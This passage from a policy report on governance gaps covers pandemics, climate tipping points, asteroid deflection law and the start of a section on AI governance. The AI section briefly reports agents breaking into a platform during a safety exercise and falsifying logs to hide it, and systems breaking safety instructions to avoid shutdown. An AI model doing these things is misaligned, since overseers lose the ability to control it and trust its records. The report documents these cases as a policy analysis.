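The regulations allow strict border controls when the danger justifies them, so governments facing a disease that killed a third of its victims would need planning and supplies rather than new law. Rhodes and Kemp note that in the 2009 influenza pandemic governments put their own people first, and a deadlier disease would make vaccine exports even harder to defend to voters. If enough workers died or stayed at home, water, power and food supplies might fail. Health ministries can't run these systems alone, which is one reason the UN Secretary-General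 has proposed an Emergency Platform to bring agencies together in a major crisis.

The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which Rhodes and Kemp cite, found no country fully prepared for an epidemic and judged countries unready for a globally catastrophic biological event. Even its higher scores call for caution, since the United States ranked first and Britain second, and both had high death rates in 2020. Laboratories and written plans evidently don't guarantee that a government will use them well.

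### Coverage by function

The world has a better warning system for pandemics than for nuclear or biological attacks, and the WHO has a clear mandate to run it. The table shows the situation as of December 2026.

| Function | Who performs it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | The WHO; national health agencies; the animal and plant agencies | Good for natural outbreaks, weak for extreme or engineered ones |
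| Make rules | The International Health Regulations; the Pandemic Agreement, once in force | Good on reporting. Outside influenza, no global system for sharing samples and vaccines is in force (rule gap), and the United States rejects the amendments (membership gap) |
| Verify | Governments, at the WHO's request | Weak. The WHO can't investigate without permission (verification gap) |
| Enforce | Nobody | Absent, apart from embarrassment (enforcement gap) |
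| Warn | The WHO | Good if governments are honest and symptoms appear early |
| Respond | National governments, with help from the WHO | Partial for regional outbreaks, weak for a pandemic worse than COVID-19 (capacity gap) |
| Recover | Development banks and general UN agencies | Partial after a pandemic like COVID-19. No body has the task of restoring societies after a far worse one (mandate gap) |

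## Climate change: rules for expected warming, and few for the extreme cases

Climate change develops far more slowly than an outbreak, and governments have had decades of notice. The world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). It is now warming by around a quarter of a degree per decade, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. In 2019 Rhodes and Kemp found many institutions covering climate science, emissions and adaptation, but very little coverage of extreme warming or abrupt changes.

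### Treaties, scientists and funds

The parent treaty is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Governments adopted it in 1992, and almost every state has joined. Members promised to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but didn't specify the level. They meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP), and a secretariat in Bonn collects their reports.

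The Paris Agreement of 2015, open only to members of the Convention, set temperature targets for this aim. Its members seek to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate science for governments but does no research of its own. Every five to eight years, hundreds of volunteer scientists assess the published studies, and governments approve the main summary line by line. A government can't easily dispute findings it has approved, but it can try to weaken the wording before approving it. The IPCC is not allowed to tell governments which policies to adopt.

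Several funds help developing countries pay for their response to climate change. The Green Climate Fund, the largest, pays for both cutting emissions and preparing for a hotter climate. The Adaptation Fund pays only for preparation, and a newer fund helps countries after climate disasters. All three depend on what governments choose to give.

Governments have accepted stricter rules for one small group of gases. A 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, requires members to phase down the hydrofluorocarbons in refrigerators and air conditioners on a fixed schedule. But few companies make these gases, and substitutes exist. Governments have negotiated nothing comparable for coal, oil and gas.

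### The pledge cycle

Every five years, each member of the Paris Agreement submits a national plan, known as a nationally determined contribution, with an emissions target it chooses itself. Each plan is supposed to go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but no official can reject a weak plan. A government must adopt policies aimed at meeting its target, but missing the target doesn't automatically break the treaty.

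Most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting their climate plans for 2035. About two thirds of countries had submitted one by the time of the UN Environment Programme's latest *Emissions Gap Report*, summarized in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

Every two years, governments report their emissions and their progress toward their targets. Independent experts review the reports for errors and omissions, and other governments can ask questions in public. Outsiders can also compare the figures with fuel statistics and satellite measurements. This makes the system better than the Biological Weapons Convention's, where the forms governments submit go unchecked. But the reviewers don't judge whether the targets are strong enough.

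Members then assess their collective progress in a "global stocktake", without judging whether any particular country has done enough. In the first, which ended in Dubai in 2023, they agreed on the need to transition away from fossil fuels. The second is due in 2028, and governments should use it to write their next plans.

The Paris Agreement requires its compliance committee of 12 experts to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee can open a case if a government fails to submit a plan or a report, but the rules forbid it to consider what the plan contains. It can discuss the problem, help the government find advice or money, recommend a timetable and record that the government missed its deadline.

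The Paris Agreement was designed without penalties for missing targets. Under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, a rich country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall later, with a 30% penalty. Canada was on course to miss its target badly and announced in 2011 that it was leaving. The United States had never ratified the protocol. A Paris Agreement with penalties would probably have had far fewer members and might not have cut emissions any further.

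The evidence on whether pledges work is mixed. Desdemona Despair reproduces the UN programme's finding that climate policies do reduce emissions, and that solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts since 2015. But over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, points out that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set themselves very easy targets.

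### Where current policies lead

The UN Environment Programme published its latest projections in October 2026. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the main ones, and Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026) adds a projection of 2.7°C of warming if governments keep only the pledges that don't depend on foreign help. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives a research group's separate estimates.

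| If governments... | UN programme, warming by 2100 | Climate Action Tracker, with range |
|---|---|---|
| continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C (2.2–3.4°C) |
| meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C (2.1–3.2°C) |
| also meet every net-zero target | 2.1°C | 1.9°C (1.5–2.4°C) |

Jendrischik (2026) explains in *Emissions Gap Report 2026* that the UN programme's 2.8°C figure is the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below. The middle estimate, with even odds on either side, must therefore be lower. Warming also has about a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2.8°C, and a 10% chance of exceeding 3.4°C. Under current policies, temperatures would keep rising after 2100.

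Differences of a tenth or two of a degree between projections mean little. Borenstein (2026), in *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal ‘in the next few years’*, reports that in September the same UN programme had put warming under current policies at 2.6°C. The uncertainty about very high warming is more serious, because the simple climate models behind most of these projections represent sudden changes, such as the loss of an ice sheet or a rainforest, poorly or not at all. The real chance of such warming could therefore be greater than projected.

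The UN programme has given up on keeping warming to 1.5°C with only a small overshoot. In the best scenario it still considers feasible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. According to Desdemona Despair, this would require cutting emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035 and removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. Current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15% over that period, and nobody knows whether that much carbon dioxide can be removed.

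### Is extreme warming an existential risk?

Warming of 3 or 4°C would do enormous harm, but it's hard to see how the heat alone could kill everyone. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated when humid heat would become fatal even to healthy people resting in the shade. They found that some regions would reach this limit at about 7°C of global warming, but most places where people now live would reach it only at 11 or 12°C.

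Researchers therefore disagree mainly about indirect effects. Kemp and colleagues wrote in *Climate Endgame* that climate change could contribute to wars and epidemics, strain many societies at once, and leave survivors less able to recover from a different disaster. They also argued that scientists had neglected the worst scenarios. Matthew Burgess and two colleagues replied in 2022 that researchers had, if anything, paid too much attention to implausibly high emissions.

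Estimates of the existential risk from climate change vary widely. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put it at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century, far below his figures for engineered pandemics and AI. John Halstead, who wrote a long report on the question in 2022, guessed 1 in 100,000 for the indirect risk. Nobody has a reliable model of how societies collapse, so neither estimate is based on one.

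The sceptics are probably right that climate change is unlikely to cause human extinction, but their case against a global catastrophe is weaker. Several failed harvests in a row, together with export bans and a war between nuclear powers, could kill a tenth of the world's population, and a hotter climate would make those harvest failures more likely. A one-in-ten chance of passing 3.4°C is also high by ordinary safety standards. Engineers often design big dams to survive a flood with about a 1% chance of happening in a century.

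### A treaty without an alarm

A tipping point is a threshold past which a change sustains itself, even if temperatures stop rising. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. In an essay for the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Manjana Milkoreit of the University of Oslo counts more than 20 parts of the climate system that could tip, including ocean currents, forests and monsoons. She writes that warm-water coral reefs have already tipped. One such change could set off others. Meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation, a system of currents that warms Europe, and a weaker circulation could dry out rainforests.

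Milkoreit argues that climate institutions assume gradual, predictable and reversible change. Governments set temperature targets, scientists work out how much carbon the world can still emit, and countries review progress every five years in the global stocktake. In her view, the stocktake is too tied to national interests and short cycles to deal with a sudden, permanent shift.

If scientists concluded in 2027 that the Atlantic circulation was close to collapse, no treaty would trigger faster action in response. The IPCC could include the finding in its next assessment, which might be years away. The Convention's secretariat couldn't demand emergency cuts, and governments wouldn't have to submit new plans until after the 2028 stocktake. Governments could agree on faster action at the next COP, but only by consensus. The Security Council can impose duties, but in 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution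 that only asked the Council to consider climate change in its work on conflicts.

The main objection is that the treaties already reduce the extreme risks by cutting emissions, which makes 2°C of warming less likely and 4°C much less likely. The 1.5°C goal was also partly a precaution against tipping points. An alarm might not be useful, because the thresholds are uncertain. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the Greenland ice sheet would tip at about 1.5°C, but gave a range from 0.8 to 3°C. By the time scientists were sure, it could be too late to stop the melting.

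This is a good argument for cutting emissions now, but it doesn't justify having no other plan, because governments aren't cutting emissions fast enough to rule out the worst outcomes. Warning signs could also help people move crops, ports and cities, even when nobody could stop the change.

### What has changed since 2019

Scientists have made the most progress. In its 2021 report the IPCC gave unusual space to unlikely but very damaging outcomes. It couldn't rule out a sea-level rise of nearly two metres by 2100 under very high emissions, about twice its likely range. In 2025 governments approved an outline of the next report with a chapter on abrupt changes and tipping points. They haven't agreed when to publish it, and Lebanon24's *العالم أمام 4 سنوات حاسمة.. تحذير أممي من كارثة مناخية* reports concern that it may come too late for the 2028 stocktake.

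More than a hundred researchers also contributed to the *Global Tipping Points* reports of 2023 and 2025, and Milkoreit helped lead the work on governance. But the reports are independent, so governments haven't approved them and have no duty to respond.

Early warning has improved less. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, began spending £81 million on instruments and models to detect tipping points in Greenland and the North Atlantic. The same year, Iceland's government classed a collapse of the Atlantic circulation as a threat to national security. Both were national decisions, and the UN's programme, *Early Warnings for All*, doesn't cover tipping points. It aims to extend warnings of storms, floods and heatwaves to everyone by the end of 2027.

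The COPs have done the least. In 2022 they recognised the need to better understand how warming affects the world's ice, including tipping points. But they assigned nobody to watch for tipping points and set no level of danger at which members would have to act. The claim that climate law neglects extreme cases is therefore still true of the rules, but no longer of the scientists' work.

### The failed pact in Antalya

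At COP31, governments had a chance to say how they would respond to warming above 1.5°C. Turkey hosted the conference in Antalya, and Australia led the negotiations. It opened on 9 November 2026 and ended two days late, on 22 November, without an overall agreement.

The proposed "Antalya Pact" acknowledged that temperatures would pass 1.5°C and that countries needed to limit how far and for how long, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). It mentioned carbon capture but not fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected it. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) also lists Britain as an opponent.

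The two sides blame each other. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) accuse the EU of threatening to walk out when many developing countries would have accepted the text. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says that a small group had first blocked any wording on fossil fuels. Both accounts could be true, because the Convention's members have never agreed on voting rules and so decide by consensus, which means a determined minority on either side could stop a deal.

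Members adopted 46 decisions on narrower matters, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. They settled a long dispute over control of the Adaptation Fund and approved a plan for measuring how well countries adapt. But they couldn't agree on a baseline for an earlier promise to triple adaptation finance, so nobody can say exactly how much money it requires. Talks on what national plans should contain, and on how the Convention makes decisions, also failed. Both topics go back on the agenda for COP32 in Addis Ababa in 2027.

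The collapse didn't change anyone's legal duties under the Paris Agreement. The pact, which Mail & Guardian describes as a political statement, would not have filled the gap on extreme warming either. But it would have committed governments to the idea that the height and duration of the overshoot matter, which is a first step towards any rule about tipping points.

### The American withdrawals

The United States, the largest emitter after China, left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026. Earlier that month President Trump had ordered a withdrawal from the Convention itself, the IPCC and dozens of other organisations, and his government left the Green Climate Fund. A country leaves the Convention one year after it gives formal notice, so the United States was still a member in December 2026.

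Leaving the Convention is the more serious step. Only its members can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin both. President Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement within a month in 2021, but lawyers disagree about whether returning to the Convention would need a new Senate vote.

The direct effect on temperature looks modest. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming in 2100. Último Segundo reports a UN estimate of 0.1 to 0.2°C, which also seems to count Trump's weakening of domestic policies. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, according to NDTV.

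The withdrawal has also distorted the measured gap between what governments have pledged and what their policies would achieve. The Mail & Guardian reports that this gap appears to have narrowed, mainly because the UN programme no longer counts the American pledge.

Climate science may suffer more than the projections suggest. American researchers can still contribute to IPCC reports if other organisations nominate them, but the panel depends on voluntary payments from governments and can no longer count on American money. American satellites and ocean instruments, which no international body could quickly replace, also supply much of the data scientists would use to spot a tipping point.

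### What the International Court changed

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. The General Assembly had asked for it after a campaign that law students in the Pacific started and Vanuatu's government took up.

The judges were unanimous in treating 1.5°C as the main temperature goal of the Paris Agreement and in rejecting the argument that governments may put whatever they like in their plans. A plan must be able to contribute adequately to the goal, and a government must make a serious effort to carry it out. A state that fails to act, for example by continuing to license or subsidise fossil fuels, may be breaking international law. It could then have to stop and, if the harm can be traced to it, pay compensation.

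The court also found that a general duty to prevent serious environmental harm applies to every state, including those outside the climate treaties. Leaving the Paris Agreement therefore doesn't free the United States from all its obligations. The duty calls for precaution where the science is uncertain, which gives lawyers an argument about tipping points that the Paris Agreement doesn't provide.

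But an advisory opinion is not binding, and the court can hear a lawsuit between states only if both accept its authority. The United States and China have not given general consent. The opinion will probably matter most in national courts, where judges can give orders to their own governments. The international court called climate change an "existential threat", meaning a grave danger to people and ecosystems. It did not find that climate change might end humanity.

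### Coverage by function

By December 2026, climate change had better scientific assessment than any of the threats covered so far, and almost every state had accepted rules to address it. Those rules were weakest for the most extreme warming scenarios.

| Function | Who performs it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | The IPCC; the UN Environment Programme | Very good for expected warming, partial for extreme warming and tipping points |
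| Make rules | The Convention; the Paris Agreement; the Montreal Protocol | Partial. Governments choose their own targets, and no rule responds to tipping points (rule gap). The United States is outside the Paris Agreement (membership gap) |
| Verify | Expert reviewers; independent scientists | Good for emissions. No reviewer judges whether a target is adequate (verification gap) |
| Enforce | The compliance committee; some national courts | Very weak internationally (enforcement gap) |
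| Warn | The World Meteorological Organization and national weather services; research projects | Good and improving for dangerous weather. No body has the job of declaring that a tipping point is near (mandate gap) |
| Respond | National governments; the climate funds; disaster agencies | Weak. Promised money for adaptation has no agreed baseline (capacity gap), and no treaty governs attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight (rule gap) |
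| Recover | The loss and damage fund; development banks | Weak. By COP31, 119 countries had asked the fund for $2.8 billion, several times what donors had pledged (capacity gap) |

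## Asteroids: who watches, and who would decide to act

If astronomers put the chance of an asteroid impact above 1%, they warn every government in the world. *A system under stress* (Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, 2026) points out that the collapse of the Atlantic circulation is far likelier and has no comparable arrangement. No climate treaty sets a level of danger at which governments must react to a tipping point. The paper is right about the difference in warning, but passing 1% leads only to a formal notice and some meetings, and nobody has the authority to decide what happens next.

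Astronomers understand the danger from the largest asteroids fairly well. The Global Challenges Foundation reports that they have found more than 96% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, which are big enough to cool the whole planet. None of those found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Asteroids between 140 metres and a kilometre wide could kill millions of people. Astronomers have found about 11,000 objects over 140 metres, which is probably fewer than half of the total. Comets from the outer solar system are rarer but could arrive with only a year or so of warning.

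### Who does what

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is a forum of governments that decides by consensus. In 2013 it endorsed two new groups, a few months after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,500 people. Neither group is based on a treaty, and their members pay for their own work.

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) has 81 members, including observatories, universities and space agencies. Observers send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts. Three centres, one at NASA and two in Italy, then calculate separately whether an object might hit the Earth. A NASA official coordinates the network.

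The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) consists of 20 space agencies and is chaired by the European Space Agency (ESA). Its members study how to deflect an asteroid and can recommend a mission. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs serves as its secretariat and passes the network's warnings to all UN members.

The SMPAG thresholds for action combine probability, size and time.

| Step | Chance of impact | Width | Time to impact |
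|---|---|---|---|
| The network warns governments | Over 1% | Over 10 m | Any |
| Authorities prepare on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
| The advisory group plans missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |

These recommendations are not binding. No international body is in charge of preparation on the ground, which falls to national disaster agencies.

### The first real test

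On 27 December 2024, a NASA-funded telescope in Chile spotted an asteroid, 2024 YR4, two days after its closest approach to Earth. The first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Further observations usually bring such a figure down to zero. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that this one instead rose to about 0.5% on 21 January by NASA's calculation and above 1% on 27 January.

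An asteroid's estimated probability of impact can rise without the asteroid changing course. At first astronomers know its orbit only roughly, so it could be anywhere in a long, thin region of space on the date of the possible impact. New measurements shrink that region. As long as the Earth remains inside, it takes up a larger share of the region and the probability rises. If the asteroid is going to miss, the Earth eventually falls outside the region and the probability drops sharply.

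The network issued its first formal warning on 29 January. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the probability of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's width at 40 to 90 metres, with possible blast damage up to 50 km from the impact. The UN office notified all member states the next day. The advisory group met on 31 January and again on 5 February, when the probability was 1.6%. Both times it decided that it was too early for specific plans, according to its web page, *Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*.

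NASA's estimate of the chance of an impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, while the two Italian centres had 2.8% and 2.3%. NASA's figure fell below 1% within three days and was 0.004% by 24 February. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) ruled out any significant chance of an impact for the next century.

There was still about a 4% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. The James Webb Space Telescope observed it again on 18 and 26 February 2026, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) says it will pass more than 20,000 km from the Moon. It is no longer a danger to Earth or the Moon.

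The warning system worked well. Governments had the notice within three days of the impact probability passing 1%, and three independent calculations supported it. The advisory group's decision to wait was sensible, because astronomers expected better data by April. If that data had not shown whether the asteroid would hit, they would have had to wait until June 2028 to see it again, leaving about four and a half years to design, build and fly a mission.

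Asteroid 2024 YR4 was only about 60 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city but not a civilisation. The danger passed before anyone had to make a hard decision, so it was a good test of detection and warning but of little else.

### Dependence on the United States

NASA-funded telescopes have discovered well over 90% of known near-Earth asteroids. NASA is also by far the largest funder of this work, with a planetary defence budget of about $300 million a year. It pays for the Minor Planet Center and runs one of the three centres that calculate impacts. Rhodes and Kemp worried in 2019 that a major partner might withdraw, and a withdrawal by the United States would matter most.

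The United States has not withdrawn from the asteroid groups, which weren't among the dozens of organisations that President Trump ordered his government to leave in January 2026. Money is the more likely problem. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by nearly half, though Congress rejected most of the cut. That October, SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) did not list NASA among the agencies represented. NASA contributed by recording instead, probably because a government shutdown had sent most of its staff home.

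How easily other countries could take over depends on the task. Wildfires forced NASA's laboratory in California to close in January 2025, just as the estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth was rising. The laboratory's servers went down, but the centres in Italy kept calculating and a NASA specialist kept working from his home in Idaho.

The giant Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico collapsed in December 2020, and nobody has built another like it. Borzych reports that Lance Benner, a NASA radar specialist, thinks Arecibo would probably have ruled out an impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4 early on. The episode might then have ended before the UN heard about it.

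If American funding fell sharply, the existing catalogue would still be useful, because astronomers can predict the orbits of most large asteroids for decades. But they would find far fewer new asteroids, and most of the unknown ones are small. Dependence on American funding is also likely to increase, because the two instruments that should multiply discoveries about tenfold, the Rubin Observatory in Chile and the NEO Surveyor space telescope, are both American projects.

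The ability to send spacecraft is more widely shared. Europe and Japan plan to launch missions in 2028 to the asteroid Apophis, which will pass close to Earth safely in 2029, according to NASA Watch. China plans its own asteroid deflection test.

### How to move an asteroid

In September 2022 NASA showed that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's orbit. Its DART probe crashed into Dimorphos, a body about 150 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid, and shortened each orbit by about 33 minutes. Dimorphos was a good target because neither asteroid was on course for the Earth, and astronomers could measure the change with ordinary telescopes. ESA's Hera spacecraft was due to arrive at the end of 2026 to examine the damage.

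The DART collision changed the speed of Dimorphos by less than 3 millimetres a second. Such a small change can be enough to prevent an impact, because the Earth moves its own width in about seven minutes and an asteroid that arrives a little early or late will miss. A common rule of thumb is that shifting an asteroid by one Earth radius takes a speed change of about 7 cm a second divided by the number of years before impact. A push like DART's would therefore have to come about 25 years before impact to deflect an asteroid of that size aimed at the middle of the Earth.

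An asteroid a kilometre wide would be almost 300 times as heavy as Dimorphos. Unless people had many decades of warning, a nuclear explosion near its surface would probably be the only way to push it hard enough to make it miss Earth.

### Who decides, and who pays?

Asteroid 2024 YR4 might have hit somewhere along a line across the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa, the Arabian Sea and South Asia. Suppose another asteroid of the same size has the same line of possible impact points, and astronomers are now certain it will hit Nigeria in eight years. Speeding it up or slowing it down would move the impact point along the line, either east across Ethiopia and then India, or west across the Atlantic and then Venezuela, until the asteroid missed the Earth.

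A mission could also fall short and move the impact instead of preventing it. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Nigeria, which is at the center of the Earth as seen from the asteroid. By a rough geometric estimate, half the necessary push would move the impact to Ethiopia or the open Atlantic, depending on the direction. A push 5% too weak would move it to India or Venezuela. The spacecraft's collision with the asteroid might also break it up and scatter the pieces.

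Deflecting the asteroid west looks like the better choice, but Venezuelans were in no danger before the mission. They might reasonably say that Nigeria should evacuate the area instead, since the blast would reach only about 50 km. Nigerians might answer that an evacuation can't save a city. Neither government could fly the mission itself, so in practice whichever space agency had a suitable rocket would decide. No treaty names a body that could order, permit or forbid the launch.

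The advisory group can only recommend. A single member, such as Venezuela, could block a consensus in the UN committee, but that wouldn't stop a launch. Only the Security Council might claim the power to decide. In 2014 it called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace, and it could probably say the same about an asteroid. But any of its five permanent members could veto a decision, and they include the countries most likely to fly the mission.

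The preparatory work isn't finished either. In October 2025, SMPAG was still working on criteria for where to aim a deflection, on the consequences of a failed mission, and on the possible use of nuclear explosives. Half of its 20 member agencies, including those of China, Japan and Russia, had nobody on its legal working group. The working group's next questions were about how spacecraft might interfere with each other at the asteroid Apophis.

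Existing space law settles little of this. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states may use space without permission. They must act with "due regard" to other states' interests, and consult those states if a mission might interfere harmfully with their activities in space. Nigeria's rescuers might therefore have to consult other governments, but they wouldn't need Venezuela's consent.

The Liability Convention of 1972 makes a launching state pay for damage that its "space object" does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. Its drafters had falling rockets and satellites in mind. An asteroid isn't a space object, but Venezuela would argue that the spacecraft caused the impact there. No court has ruled on such a case. A claims commission could hear the dispute, but its award would be binding only if both sides had agreed to that. The best-known claim followed the crash of a Soviet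 nuclear-powered satellite in Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had asked for.

No treaty requires a state to deflect an asteroid, so a government that did nothing would probably owe nothing. A failed attempt might leave it with an enormous bill, which gives governments a reason not to try.

### The nuclear option

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans its members from carrying out nuclear explosions in space, even peaceful ones. The United States, Russia and Britain are members, but China and France never joined. The Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit or stationing them in space. Lawyers disagree about whether a device flown straight to an asteroid would count as "stationed", or even as a weapon.

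A government could leave the test ban on three months' notice, or ask the Security Council to authorise the explosion. It could also plead necessity, a defence in customary law for breaking a rule to avert a grave and imminent danger. The defence fails if the act seriously damages another state's essential interests, so it would be weaker if the mission put Venezuela at risk.

The 1963 treaty banning nuclear explosions in space probably wouldn't stop anyone from using a nuclear device to deflect a kilometre-wide asteroid on course for Earth. Governments would also have less reason to quarrel about where it might land, because everybody would suffer from the impact. The ban matters more beforehand, because its members can't legally test a nuclear deflection in space and the first attempt might have to be the real one. But there is a good reason to keep the ban, since without inspectors other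 states couldn't easily tell a planetary defence test from a weapons test.

### Does any of this need a treaty?

Voluntary arrangements work for asteroid detection mainly because nobody gains from hiding an asteroid. A country may lose trade if its health ministry reports an outbreak, but an observatory loses nothing by reporting an asteroid, and astronomers elsewhere can check the claim. No government has to give up a weapon or close a power station, and one rich country can do most of the detection for everybody. These conditions are unusual, so the success of the warning network is very weak evidence that voluntary arrangements would be enough for pathogens or warheads.

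Deflection is different because countries could have opposing interests. The case against a treaty is that it would take years to negotiate, would give more governments a chance to delay an urgent mission, and might not be needed for centuries. This is a fair objection to giving a large committee a veto, but a less convincing one to settling in advance who must be consulted and who pays if a mission fails. Governments could agree on those questions much more easily now, while none knows which countries would be under an asteroid's path.

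### Coverage by function

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Function | Who performs it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | The warning network, mostly with NASA's money | Very good for the largest asteroids, partial for smaller ones and comets. A large American cut would open a capacity gap |
| Make rules | The UN space committee; general space treaties | Weak. No rule says who may deflect an asteroid or clearly says who pays for a failure (rule gap) |
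| Verify | Three calculation centres; observatories worldwide | Very good for predictions. Nobody has the job of inspecting a nuclear deflection mission (verification gap) |
| Enforce | Nobody, unless the Security Council acts | Hardly needed for detection. Absent for deflection (enforcement gap) |
| Warn | The warning network; the UN space office | Very good once astronomers have seen the object. Weak for small asteroids that approach from the Sun's direction |
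| Respond | The advisory group; national space agencies | Partial. One deflection test has succeeded, but no spacecraft is on standby (capacity gap) and no body has the task of deciding on a mission (mandate gap) |
| Recover | General disaster agencies | Weak for a regional disaster. No body has the task after a global one (mandate gap) |

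## Artificial intelligence: which bodies have a mandate, and over what

An AI company may keep quiet about an accident because its best systems are trade secrets, its government may want them for the armed forces, and an admission could bring lawsuits and new regulation. In 2019 Rhodes and Kemp found no international law that dealt directly with advanced AI. Governments have since set up a scientific panel, a UN forum, a European treaty, a network of testing institutes and a dialogue between the United States and China. Of the new arrangements, only a European Union law lets officials examine a company's AI model and fine the company.

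People worry about three kinds of AI catastrophe. Criminals or terrorists might misuse AI to attack power grids or make weapons. Developers might lose control of a system that pursues unintended aims and resists attempts to stop it. Armed forces might hand decisions to software that acts faster than anyone can check. Nobody can put a reliable probability on any of these, and experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. But small losses of control have already happened. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026. The agents, which ran on OpenAI's models, also falsified logs to hide their actions.

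### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members from every region. They serve three-year terms and don't answer to any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

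The panel's job is to summarise existing research for governments once a year. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* points out that the panel's role is scientific, not regulatory. It can't inspect a laboratory or demand a company's test results, and the Assembly limited its work to civilian AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a first, preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The central warning on the panel's *Preliminary Report* page is that safeguards can't keep up with the growth of AI's abilities. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes the finding that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". In laboratory tests, some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also found that most countries lack the expertise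 to assess the most capable models. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the panel counted more than 40 sets of rules and ethical guidelines worldwide, but hardly anyone has tested whether they work.

The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which officials want proof before they regulate but may get it only when it is too late to act. Climate scientists face the same problem with tipping points, though they usually have decades. The panel reports yearly, much faster than the IPCC. But its seven subjects range from child safety to farming, so catastrophic risk shares space with many other topics. Its members also rely largely on published research, while AI companies know the most about the newest systems.

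The second body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a discussion forum open to all UN members. Governments held the first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027. The forum has no power to make rules.

### A treaty that leaves out defence

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The signatories include the European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and the United States. The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members. At the start of 2026, it did not yet have enough ratifications.

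Parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. They must assess risks, offer remedies to people whose rights AI has violated, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with those values. But the exemptions cover much of what could go catastrophically wrong:

- National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
- Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law.
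- Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy.
- Each government chooses whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or to deal with them by "other appropriate measures".

The research exemption is the most problematic of these for existential risk. A company may be most likely to lose control of a system before release, when its staff don't yet know what the system can do and haven't added all the safeguards. The treaty binds the states that join but provides no international inspectors. Governments report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss problems and make recommendations.

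### European law outside Europe

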